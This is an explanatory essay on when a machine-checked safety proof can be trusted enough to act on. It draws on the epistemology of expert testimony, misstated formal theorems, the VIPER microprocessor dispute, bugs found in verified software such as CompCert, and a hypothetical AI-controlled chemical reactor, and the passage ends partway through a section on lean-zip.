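# When a High-Stakes Proof Can Be Trusted Enough to Act On

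## What a safety proof is and why people rely on proofs they cannot check

A mathematical proof is an argument that leads from stated assumptions to a conclusion, called a theorem, with each step following from the ones before it. A safety proof shows that, under stated assumptions, a system such as a program or a machine never does a specified harmful thing, or does it with at most a specified probability. Engineers have written safety proofs for railway signalling, microprocessors and cryptographic software.

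The people who must decide whether to act on a safety proof usually cannot check it. They may be officials licensing a plant, judges in a negligence case or directors approving a product. The people who live next to the plant have even less basis for judging the proof. How any of them can reasonably trust it is partly a question about mathematics and partly an old question about trusting experts.

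### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians write most of their proofs in ordinary prose mixed with symbols, and they skip steps that a trained reader can supply. In a formal proof, the author writes out every step in a formal language so that a program can check each one against fixed rules of logic. The claim must also be written in that language, and this version is called the formal statement. Engineers also call it the specification when the claim is about a system. Turning an ordinary statement or proof into a formal one is called formalisation.

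The software for this work is called a proof assistant; Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light are well-known examples. A proof assistant is a large program, with many tools that search for proofs or fill in dull steps. Nobody has to trust most of it because, as Avigad, Ganor and colleagues explain in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), a small and carefully written part, the kernel, checks the finished proof. If a faulty tool has produced a bad proof, the kernel rejects it. Users do have to trust the kernel, the compiler that turned its code into a running program, the operating system, the hardware, and any assumption that the proof uses without proving it. Together these make up the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the verdict to be right. (Avigad and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the kernel alone.) Kernels occasionally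 have soundness bugs, which let them accept a proof of something false.

A very small example is the theorem that 17 plus 18 equals 35. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich mentions it in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* as something that Lean will certify although it interests nobody. In a proof assistant, the whole numbers start from zero, and each later number is the successor of the one before. Two rules define addition. The zero rule is that *a* plus zero is *a*. The successor rule is that *a* plus the successor of *b* is the successor of *a* plus *b*. Since 18 is the successor of 17, the successor rule turns 17 + 18 into the successor of 17 + 17. Eighteen uses of the rule reduce the sum to 17 + 0 with the successor taken eighteen times. By the zero rule, 17 + 0 is 17, and counting eighteen on from 17 gives 35. (Proof assistants have shortcuts for arithmetic, but this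 is the logic.) The kernel checks only that each step matches a rule, symbol for symbol.

The kernel does not check that "plus" is defined as addition. If someone defined "plus" so that any two numbers add up to 35, the kernel would still accept the theorem, and it would also accept 2 + 2 = 35. Avigad and colleagues give a similar example with multiplication. If the definition in the proof assistant is not really multiplication, a proof that *x* times *y* equals *y* times *x* establishes nothing about multiplication.

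So a proof establishes only its formal statement, under assumptions that can be substantial. Avigad and colleagues proved a theorem about a certificate, published on a blockchain, that a program has run to completion. They verified the algebra behind the certificate but did not model the code that collects messages from the system's components, so the theorem assumes that this code is correct. It also assumes that a randomly chosen number falls outside a small set of bad values, which leaves a negligible probability of error. Any specialist can read both assumptions, but someone who hears only that "Lean has verified the system" will not learn of either.

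### The reactor

Suppose a company runs a chemical reactor, a steel vessel in which a reaction gives off heat and gas. Human operators now control it by adjusting the feed and the cooling. The company asks the safety regulator for permission to give this job to an AI system. Its main evidence is a machine-checked proof, supplied by the firm that sells the AI system, that the pressure in the vessel never exceeds 80 bar, about 80 times atmospheric pressure. The proof runs to several hundred thousand lines, most of them written by an AI system. The official handling the application has three months to review it. She has an engineering degree but cannot read the proof. The neighbouring town's council has hired a consultant who thinks that granting the permit would be reckless.

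If the claim is false and the official grants the permit, the vessel may burst, kill workers and send a toxic cloud over the town. Refusing the permit is also risky, because human operators make mistakes, perhaps more of them.

The theorem is that the pressure never exceeds 80 bar if the plant starts in its normal state, the pressure sensor is never wrong by more than 1 bar, the relief valve opens within two seconds of a command, and the reaction never gives off heat faster than a given rate. Proofs of this kind often work by finding a set of safe states, here combinations of pressure, temperature and feed, all at 80 bar or less. The prover shows that the plant starts inside the set and that no single step leads out of it. The plant therefore never leaves, because leaving would take a first step out. If the valve sticks for ten seconds, one of the theorem's assumptions fails, so the theorem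 is still true but no longer guarantees that the plant's pressure stays within the limit.

### Taking proofs on trust

Mathematicians, like the official, often rely on proofs they have not checked. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) reports that some mathematicians re-prove even classical theorems before relying on them, but many others take results from the literature as black boxes. It quotes the mathematician Thomas Hales on a theorem of Frederick Almgren's whose preprint is 1,728 pages long. Hales wondered whether he could cite the theorem on the reputations of its author and editors alone, and thought he would be very fortunate to work through the proof in a year. This evidence is anecdotal, but the length of such proofs makes it hard to doubt.

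However, many mathematicians want to hear that several experts have checked a proof before they build on it. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) defends this habit on the grounds that experts with different backgrounds check a proof in different ways, so each further check makes an undetected error less likely.

Proof assistants have made some of this trust unnecessary. In an online project that began in 2024, volunteers settled 22,028,942 questions about whether one algebraic law implies another. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Equational Theories Project* that human moderators could not have reviewed work on that scale, so contributors had to enter their proofs in Lean, which checked them automatically, no matter who had written them. Everyone still had to trust Lean, and there was little room to misread the statements because they were short and all of one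 form. A formal statement about a reactor is easier to misread because it is long and one of a kind.

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig gave an influential account of how people rely on evidence they do not have. Suppose A has evidence for a claim *p* and B has none. Hardwig argues that B can still reasonably believe *p*, even if B could never understand A's evidence, as long as B has good grounds for thinking that A's reasons are sound. One of his examples is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known where a given number in the paper came from. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things secondhand, or only the group as a whole knows the result and no individual member does.

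Hardwig adds that B's reasons do not strengthen the case for *p*. If the regulator trusts the supplier, the insurer trusts the regulator and the town trusts the insurer, the only evidence that the vessel is safe is still the supplier's. The chain also has to end with someone who has that evidence. For a very long proof that an AI system wrote and a kernel checked, there may be no such person. The chain then ends in a program, and the official needs grounds for thinking that the program gives correct results on this kind of proof, which is closer to trusting a thermometer than trusting a witness.

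According to Hardwig, a layman may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. Otherwise, he argues, the layman should usually defer. In a later paper, "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), he described such trust as "at least partially blind".

### Five kinds of evidence

Alvin Goldman (2001) thought that a novice could do better than blind trust. In *Experts*, he lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to reasonably favour one of two experts who disagree: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. The official has two experts, the supplier's proof engineer and the council's consultant, so she can try all five.

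Much of what the engineer and the consultant say will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. The official cannot tell whether any step leads out of the set of safe states, though she can send someone to time whether the relief valve opens within two seconds. For the claims she cannot check, she can watch how the dispute goes. If the engineer has an answer to every objection and the consultant has none, Goldman would count that as a sign, though an inconclusive one, that the engineer knows more. The sign is weak here because the supplier can afford to prepare the engineer well, and well-prepared debaters outshine genuine experts who debate badly, as Levy (2024) objects in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. The engineer might also win every exchange while the real trouble lies in something neither of them has raised.

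Agreement from other experts sounds more solid, but it counts only so far as the experts are independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Take a reviewer X who approves 90 per cent of correct proofs and 30 per cent of flawed ones. X's approval is three times as likely if the proof is correct, so an official who starts at even odds moves to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. Approval from a further reviewer Y multiplies the odds by

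$$\frac{P(\text{Y approves} \mid \text{X approves, proof correct})}{P(\text{Y approves} \mid \text{X approves, proof flawed})}$$

If Y works separately and is as good as X, this factor is 3 again, and the official's odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether the proof is right or wrong, the factor is 1 and she stays at 75 per cent. Goldman calls such a Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X.

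Suppose the supplier sends in letters from five professors. If all five only read a summary and saw that Lean had accepted the proof, their letters together provide about as much evidence as one line of Lean's output. Levy doubts that novices can judge such agreement, because scientists rely on one another all the time and only an insider can tell healthy dependence from herding. That seems too pessimistic for this case, because an official can ask each professor which files they opened and which program they ran, and she can understand the answer.

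Credentials are an indirect form of agreement, since they show that other experts have certified this one. Hardwig points out that asking experts to rank experts only extends the layman's dependence. The reactor is harder still to judge because its safety depends on logic, control engineering and chemistry together. A first-rate logician may have no idea whether the stated limit on the reaction's heat is realistic. The official can find people with credentials in each field, but she will struggle to find anyone with credentials in checking that the formal statements match the physical equipment.

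Experts' interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. In the reactor case, knowing the two experts' interests does not help much in choosing between them, because the supplier wants a sale and the consultant's client wants a refusal. Those interests do suggest checking the formal statement and the assumptions for bias, since people choose them and a supplier with a deadline has reason to choose convenient ones. The kernel's check is less of a concern because it gives the same result for the same file whoever pays for it.

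Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence, because novices can sometimes check an expert's claim later even if they couldn't when it was made. Ordinary people cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some expertise. A claim that the pressure *never* exceeds 80 bar cannot be confirmed this way, because a plant that will burst in its twelfth year may run safely until then. The supplier's record at other plants is worth asking about, but disasters are rare enough that a few clean records show little.

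A mathematician's bad record can also mislead. In 1984 Louis de Branges announced a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, a 68-year-old problem about the coefficients of certain functions. According to ThatsMaths' *De Branges's Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021), other mathematicians did not immediately believe it because earlier results he had announced had turned out to be invalid. A team at the Steklov Institute in what is now St Petersburg confirmed that the proof was correct. Purdue University's *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem* describes earlier evidence that also did not depend on de Branges's reputation. His colleague Walter Gautschi tested the key inequality on a computer, far enough to confirm the conjecture up to the twenty-fifth coefficient, and then learned that Richard Askey and a co-author had already proved the inequality in general.

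Goldman calls the overall result "decidedly mixed". Levy is more pessimistic, and holds that novices can use these kinds of evidence only to extend trust they already have to new people and claims. Both are thinking of people like patients and jurors, who mostly have to accept whatever experts they get. A regulator has more power, because she can demand the files, pay for another check, or grant a permit with conditions. Most of the useful information she can get about the reactor will come from these steps, and it will concern the statement, the assumptions and the software more than the characters of the engineer and the consultant.

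### Valid, accepted, and good enough to act on

A proof is valid when every step follows by the rules of logic, whether or not anyone has noticed. Line Edslev Andersen (2021) writes in *The Social Epistemology of Mathematical Proof* that the mathematical community accepts a purported proof only once a number of experts have checked it. Some philosophers, who see proof as a social process, would distinguish less sharply between validity and acceptance. Whether a particular person is justified in acting on the proof is a separate question, which depends on the evidence that person has and on what is at stake.

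De Branges's proof was valid before experts accepted it. Even if the reactor proof is valid and every logician who looks at it agrees, the official is not justified in granting the permit if nobody has timed the relief valve. If the proof contains a flaw that several careful, separate checks have missed, she may be justified in relying on it and still turn out to be wrong, just as a sensible patient may follow good medical advice and do badly. How confident she needs to be in the proof also depends on the rest of the plant. Moderate confidence might be enough if a separate mechanical device would vent the vessel safely at 85 bar, well below its bursting point, whatever the AI system did, but not if the proof were the town's only protection from the cloud.

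The official should first find out exactly what the supplier proved and whether the assumptions hold in the plant. Then she should ask about the checking: how often expert readers miss errors, what changes when a proof rests on computer calculation, whether the proof checker and the software it depends on are sound, and whether others have repeated the check. Finally, she should ask who gains if people believe the proof, whether anyone needs to understand it, how much doubt remains, and what to require before she signs.

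## Finding out exactly what was proved

A valid proof can still prove the wrong claim, as in the example of 2 + 2 = 35. An official who wants to know what a supplier has proved therefore has to study the statement before the proof. She should find the formal statement in the code, read every definition it uses, list its assumptions, try it on cases where the right answer is obvious, and ask someone outside the project to restate it in plain words.

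### Two misstated theorems

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that if *n* is 3 or more, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a line of Lean that looks like this theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3 then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is different from *cⁿ*. This is false because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include zero. If *a*, *b* and *c* are 0 and *n* is 3, both sides equal 0. Lean still accepts the line as a statement, because a statement only has to be grammatical. According to Buzzard, most people who know Lean would spot the mistake at once. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than zero fixes it.

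This slip would do little harm, since Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement unless the kernel has a soundness bug. Whoever tried to prove it would get stuck and recheck the wording. A slip that leaves the statement true is worse, because Lean accepts the proof and nobody has a reason to look again.

*A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes how a project to formalise results about prime numbers obtained a proof of the wrong inequality in January 2026. The project needed an inequality containing the term *n*^(3/2). GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, translated the inequality into Lean, and the mathematician Terence Tao approved the translation because it looked right and Lean accepted it as grammatical. But Lean drops the remainder when it divides one natural number by another, so 3/2 became 1 and the term became *n*. For *n* = 100, the term should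 have been 1,000 but was 100. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal proofs, very quickly proved the mistranslated inequality. The mistake came to light in a correction, which Tao approved, that removed the proof and opened a new task for the intended inequality.

Tao calls this a minor speed bump. He says a human might have noticed that the inequality was suspiciously easy to prove, or oddly written, and that AI tools may not. He also expects that the project would have caught the mistake eventually, when the inequality did not fit into a later proof. This second safeguard works only for intermediate results, and Tao adds the condition that the final theorems must be stated correctly. The reactor theorem is a final theorem, so no later proof will use it, and an error in its statement could go unnoticed until something goes wrong at the plant.

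### Code that proves a different theorem

A formal statement can also be correct but express a different theorem from the one announced. In October 2026 OpenAI published a large collection of new mathematical results from an unreleased AI model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. By Buzzard's count on Xena, the collection had 722 papers, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. He also counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of these, roughly one in eight, the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

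One of the papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that dates from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself, but a reader told only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily believe that Lean had checked the whole conjecture.

OpenAI had not claimed that it did, as Buzzard says explicitly. His impression is that the company published while some of the formalisations were still incomplete. In the release notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that the papers were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error. Any misunderstanding came from how readers interpreted the release. *OpenAI Math Collection* catalogues part of the release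 and puts a "Lean" badge beside each group of papers that has a formalisation. The badge is accurate, but a reader still has to open the code to learn which theorem it proves.

Opening the code is sometimes enough to find out what was proved, because the main statement may be only a few lines long. But those lines use other definitions, which use further definitions. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, contains many that human experts have checked, but it often lacks the ones needed for advanced subjects. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in geometry, that takes more than 10,000 lines of new code on top of Mathlib and includes no proof. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups takes about 5,600. He recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof, the first of which is whether the formal statement matches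 the informal one. He says a human expert can typically, though not always, answer it easily.

### The VIPER microprocessor

Mathematicians who misread a theorem can correct their mistake in a few days, but if the theorem is about a product, people may have bought the product by then. This is roughly what happened in Britain with a microprocessor called VIPER, the "verifiable integrated processor for enhanced reliability". The sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives a full account in *Knowing Machines*.

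In 1986 a government advisory council suggested that mathematical proof should eventually be mandatory for any computer system whose failure could cause more than ten deaths. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, was already working on a chip that could meet such a standard. John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed it for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. They kept the chip simple so that people could reason about it, and made it stop whenever it detected an error.

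The team wanted to prove that the circuit did what its specification required. Nobody could prove this in a single step with the methods of the 1980s, so the team described the chip at four levels, each more detailed than the last, and planned to connect them.

| Level | What it describes | Connection to a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| A. Top-level specification | What each instruction should change in the chip's memory and registers (its small internal stores) | None needed |
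| B. Major-state machine | The steps the chip goes through to carry out an instruction | Cohn proved that B agrees with A |
| C. Block model | The main components and the links between them | Cohn began a proof that C agrees with A and did not finish it |
| D. Gate-level design | The circuit, in enough detail to manufacture it | RSRE compared D with C by simulation |

Cullyer spent about three weeks on a hand proof that level B agreed with level A. RSRE also hired the University of Cambridge, where the computer scientist Avra Cohn proved the same result using a proof assistant called HOL. Her proof took six person-months and more than a million steps of inference. As Cohn (1988) explains in *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor*, the major-state machine can take 24 paths through an instruction. For each path, she worked out the combined effect of the steps and proved that it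 matched the specification. She also had to show that there were no other paths.

The work turned up several errors that Cullyer's hand proof had missed. In one, the major-state machine checked the legality of the previous instruction instead of the one it had just fetched. The chips did not seem to have this fault, so Cohn concluded that the manufacturers could not have been working from the description she was verifying.

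The finished proof also didn't show that the chip's arithmetic was right. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn points out that levels A and B use the same expression for the arithmetic-logic unit, the part of the chip that does the calculating. She could therefore prove that the two levels agreed without working out what the unit computes. If that expression had given wrong sums, both levels would have given the same wrong sums and still agreed.

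Level C did describe the arithmetic, so a proof there would have been worth much more. RSRE had supplied this level partly as a drawing, which Cohn had to turn into logic, partly by guesswork. On her first attempt she swapped the names of two lines. She derived plausible-looking results from the faulty description and found the mistake only later, when she happened to look over the description. By May 1988 she had worked out what each instruction did in the block model, but she had not proved that these effects were the ones level A required. Her report, *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (1988), calls the proof "partially completed". She did not finish it, which would have taken a great deal more work for what she called, in words MacKenzie quotes, a "dwindling research interest".

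RSRE checked the circuit itself by a method it called intelligent exhaustion. An ordinary exhaustive test tries every combination of inputs, which is impractical for a 32-bit chip. But many inputs make no difference in a given case. For example, a gate that gives "on" only when both its inputs are on will give "off" whenever one of them is off, so a single test covers both values of the other. The team ran more than 6,000 such tests and found design errors that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. However, Brock and Hunt (1991) reviewed the work for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* and found no proof that the tests covered every case. The arithmetic-logic unit was too big for the method, so RSRE had tested it in four-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole.

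Level A, the top level in the chain, described how VIPER processes instructions, but not what happens when an operator resets the chip, or when the memory fails to respond and the chip has to stop itself. Proving that a lower level agreed with level A therefore could not establish that VIPER did these things properly, even if Cohn had finished every proof in the chain. Brock and Hunt note that several of the omissions were safety features, which were the reason for wanting a VIPER. They also found that nobody had proved that the specification's "addition" was ordinary addition of positive and negative whole numbers. Without that proof, they said, a programmer could not use the specification to prove that a VIPER program added two numbers correctly, though they did not say the specification's addition was wrong.

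Meanwhile the chip was on sale. Two electronics firms, Ferranti and Marconi, agreed to make prototypes, and a small company in Worcester, Charter Technologies, took a licence to sell the software customers would need. Promotional material, including Charter's brochure of December 1987, advertised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". The director of RSRE called VIPER "the first commercially available microprocessor with a proven correct design", according to an article in *The Independent* reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991).

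Cohn objected to such language in print. She wrote that a proof can cover only a description of a chip, not the physical chip itself. She added that a second advertisement, which claimed a proof for the gate-level design, "could be called a false claim". In her first paper she had already warned against a "false sense of security" and named nuclear reactor control as a place where it would be dangerous. Brock and Hunt concluded more bluntly that "VIPER has not been formally verified". Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin of a draft of their report.

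Charter said that RSRE had received Cohn's critical report in May 1988 but that Charter did not see it until mid-1989. This comes from a *Computer Weekly* article that Windley (1990) passed on in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. By then an Australian company, Teknis, had spent 18 months building a control system for railway crossings around the chip. It too was threatening to sue. The ministry answered that this was "a matter of interpretation of the words", and that nothing could be called absolutely fail-safe.

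In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry in the High Court for negligent misrepresentation of what the chip could do and of its likely market. It argued that RSRE had not proved the design and that Charter had therefore wasted its money and staff. The ministry denied this and required Charter to provide £75,000 in security for the ministry's legal costs. Charter stopped trading on 2 May, dropped the case and went into liquidation before any hearing. Its managing director blamed its losses on VIPER and on the ministry's refusal to renew other contracts. MacKenzie and two colleagues had predicted in 1987 that proofs about computers would one day force a court to rule on what a mathematical proof is, and this case came very close to doing so.

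It is hard to say who would have won. MacKenzie records that no one had found a bug in the VIPER chips, and poor sales had other causes, since VIPER was slow and customers preferred processors they knew. The ministry had a respectable argument about the meaning of "proof", because most published mathematics is not formal either and people still call it proof. I think that argument is weaker than it looks, since an informal proof also has to cover every case, and nobody had shown that the tests of the gate-level design did. Kershaw (1990) himself used the phrase "partial proof of correctness" in *VIPER project*, and advertisements could honestly have used it too.

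A buyer in 1988 could have discovered the problem just by asking RSRE for the formal statement that the gate-level design conforms to the specification, together with its proof. RSRE would have had nothing to hand over. Cohn recommended that anyone who calls a system "verified" state which levels of description the proof connects, which features it leaves out, and what it assumes about normal operation. She noted that such assumptions tend to disappear in summaries and advertisements.

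### Reading the reactor theorem

The reactor official has the supplier's summary, which is that the pressure never exceeds 80 bar under four assumptions. She asks for the formal statement, and the supplier's engineer sends her one page of code from the proof file. Its conclusion, in ordinary notation, is

$$m_k \le 80 \quad \text{for every } k = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

The page does not define *m*, so somebody has to look it up. Lean can trace every definition that a statement depends on, here perhaps 2,000 lines, which is far too much for the official to read but reasonable for an expert she hires. The expert finds that *m_k* is the sensor's reading *k* seconds after the plant starts. So the supplier's proof is about the measured pressure at each one-second sample, while the summary is about the actual pressure.

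The two can differ in the plant. The sensor may be wrong by 1 bar, so a reading of 80 is compatible with a true pressure of 81. And the theorem puts no limit on the pressure between one reading and the next. If the true pressure *p* can rise by at most *r* bar per second, then at any time *t* between reading *k* and reading *k* + 1,

$$p(t) \le m_k + 1 + r\,(t-k) \le 81 + r.$$

With *r* = 6, the vessel could reach almost 87 bar and be back under the limit by the next reading, and the theorem would still be true.

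The supplier can repair this by proving both that the readings never exceed 73 bar and that the pressure never rises faster than 6 bar per second. The true pressure then stays at or below 73 + 1 + 6 = 80 bar. The second claim might follow from the limit on the reaction's heat, but someone has to prove it. The new theorem is also harder to satisfy. The AI system may have to run the plant more cautiously, or may not be able to satisfy the theorem at all, which would be worth knowing before anyone grants a permit.

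Other definitions need the same attention. "The valve opens within two seconds" might mean it is fully open by then, or only that it has begun to move. The "normal state" in which the plant starts might exclude a restart after an emergency shutdown, much as VIPER's specification excluded resets. The controller in the theorem should be the version of the AI system that the company will install, since a proof about last year's version may not apply to it.

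The expert then lists the assumptions. Those in the statement are easy to find, and there may be more than the four in the summary, such as that a reading arrives every second. An author can also declare an assumption elsewhere in the file, where someone reading only the statement would miss it, so the expert should also check the axiom list that Lean can print, which contains the unproved assumptions on which a formal proof rests. At this stage the official only needs a complete list, and engineers at the plant can determine whether the valve really opens in two seconds.

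Trying the statement on simple cases takes little time and can expose mistakes that careful reading misses. The expert makes up pressure records and checks whether each one counts as safe under the formal conclusion. A steady 70 bar should pass and a steady 95 should fail. A record that stays at 70 except for a jump to 95 halfway between two readings should also fail, but it passes under the supplier's statement. A record at 80.9 bar would show whether the code rounds down to whole bars, which is the kind of problem Tao ran into.

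A real record from an ordinary day at the plant should satisfy all the theorem's assumptions. If it doesn't, something is wrong with them, and in the worst case no record could satisfy them. Suppose someone typed the limit on the reaction's heat as a negative number. A reaction that gives off heat can never meet that limit, so no real plant could satisfy the assumptions. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the kernel would accept a proof that the pressure under these assumptions never exceeds 80 bar, or that it never exceeds 8 bar.

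Finally, the official gives the code to someone who had no part in the project and has not seen the supplier's summary, and asks for a plain English version. This helps because people who know what a statement should mean tend to read that meaning into it, as Tao apparently did with his inequality. The plain version might begin, "If the following seven things are true, the number the pressure sensor reports once a second is never more than 80." A town councillor can see that this is different from what the supplier said.

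The plant's own engineers should also read the outsider's version. Cohn thought designers were well placed to catch mistakes that only someone with a deep understanding of the design would notice. An outside logician may not know, for example, that this reaction can raise the pressure by 6 bar in a second. Some doubt will remain even then because, as Cohn also pointed out, the designers' intentions are in their heads, and no program can compare them with a formal statement. The official can reasonably insist that the plain English version, with its full list of assumptions, replace the supplier's summary in the application.

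## Checking whether the proof's assumptions hold in the world

The official now has a plain English version of the reactor theorem and a full list of its assumptions. Suppose the supplier has also repaired the theorem so that its conclusion is about the true pressure in the vessel. She still has to find out whether the assumptions hold in the plant, which a proof assistant can't check.

A safety proof is always about a model, a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings. The reactor model consists of equations for the pressure, temperature and feed, with rules for how the valve, the sensor and the controller behave. Let a history be a complete record of what the plant does from start-up onwards, and let *M* be the set of histories that the model allows. The theorem is that the pressure stays at or below 80 bar in every history in *M*. If *W* is the set of histories that the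 real plant could produce, the theorem covers the real plant as long as

$$W \subseteq M,$$

which means that the model allows everything the plant could really do.

A model can therefore be vague and still cover what the real system does. If the model allows the valve anywhere from zero to two seconds to open, it is a poor guide to when the valve will open, but it covers every valve that opens within two seconds. A model in which the valve always takes exactly 1.2 seconds looks more precise but covers almost no real valve. A vaguer model makes the theorem harder to prove, because the theorem has to hold for more histories. If the valve takes longer than two seconds in even one test, the model leaves something out, but a thousand prompt openings do not prove that the next will be prompt.

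Different assumptions need different evidence. For hardware, such as the computer, the sensor and the valve, engineers can use timed tests, calibration records and the failure histories of similar parts, preferably parts as old and dirty as the ones in the plant. For the unproved software that carries readings and commands to and from the proved part, testers can send it late, garbled and repeated messages, or the supplier can extend the proof to cover it. Assumptions about the environment, such as the limit on the reaction's heat, need measurements under both ordinary conditions and the worst plausible ones.

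People are harder to model. An operator may silence an alarm that goes off too often, and an inspector will learn more about this from watching a night shift than from reading the manual. Ordinary failure statistics are nearly useless for attackers, because a sensor that gives a false reading once in ten thousand hours may give one whenever an attacker wants. The regulator can have specialists try to break in. Better still, the plant can install a spring-loaded relief valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, because an attacker can't control it over the network.

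### Testing software that comes with a proof

Several research groups have tested proved software to see which assumptions fail. One target was CompCert, a compiler that translates C source code into instructions for a processor. It comes with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves what the source code means. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other C compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs that each had only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning.

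Testing also found bugs in CompCert. In one test it mistranslated a comparison, so the finished program treated −1 as larger than 1. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which reads the source code and which the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from the model of the processor. One kind of PowerPC instruction can hold a 16-bit number, from −32,768 to 32,767, but the model left out this limit, so CompCert produced instructions with numbers such as −44,432. The developers had assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would catch such numbers, and it did.

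Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle part of every compiler they tested except CompCert, whose proof covers that part. The middle part rewrites programs to make them run faster. Partly because of the researchers' reports, CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the researchers had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and could no longer find wrong code in its development version. This is strong evidence because they had designed Csmith to stress the middle part, although the programs it generated did not use text strings or floating-point numbers. John Regehr, one of the researchers, later wrote that anyone who wants confidence in CompCert still has to examine its formal descriptions of C and the processor, or test it against other compilers.

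Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These systems keep copies of the same data on several computers, and the copies have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or a computer crashes. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, running the systems on simulated faulty networks and disks, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

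| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | When the network delivered a message twice, Chapar applied the update twice, which could overwrite newer data |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Tools that run the verification | 3 | When IronFleet's prover crashed, another tool reported that the program had passed |
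| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Verdi, for example, saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events. It erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between destroyed the data. Chapar's proof assumes that the network never delivers a message twice. Its developers answered, correctly, that their guarantee holds under the proof's assumptions, but it does not protect users whose network sometimes delivers duplicates.

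Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers keep their copies consistent, and found none. In four widely used unproved systems, users and developers reported 12 such mistakes in a single year. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because those systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, the proofs seem to have worked where they applied, and the faults were mostly in connecting code that typically ran to only a few hundred lines. This helps a regulator with three months, because testers can concentrate on a small part of the software. The researchers built a testing kit that concentrated on that part, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

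They also deliberately changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off its protection against repeated requests. The verifier still accepted the program, which showed that the specification did not require the protection. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, because they understood the guarantee differently. The reactor official can ask for the same kind of test. If the supplier alters the controller so that it never opens the relief valve and the proof still succeeds, the theorem cannot depend on the valve in the way everyone supposes.

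The same pattern appears in recent work on verifying software for zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic certificates that a computation is correct. Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026) reviewed this work in *SoK*. Most of it proves that a system of equations does not accept false results, but assumes without proof that the equations match the code in use.

### lean-zip

Early in 2026 an AI system, Claude, converted the widely used compression library zlib into Lean and proved theorems about the result, which is called lean-zip. Kim Morrison ran the experiment at the organisation that develops Lean and gave the AI little guidance. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, presents the main theorem. For any data *d* smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level *l*,

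$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, l)) = d.$$

By June, Lean (2026) was presenting a version in which the user sets the size limit. The theorem covers data that lean-zip has compressed, but it does not establish what happens when someone opens a damaged or malicious file from elsewhere.

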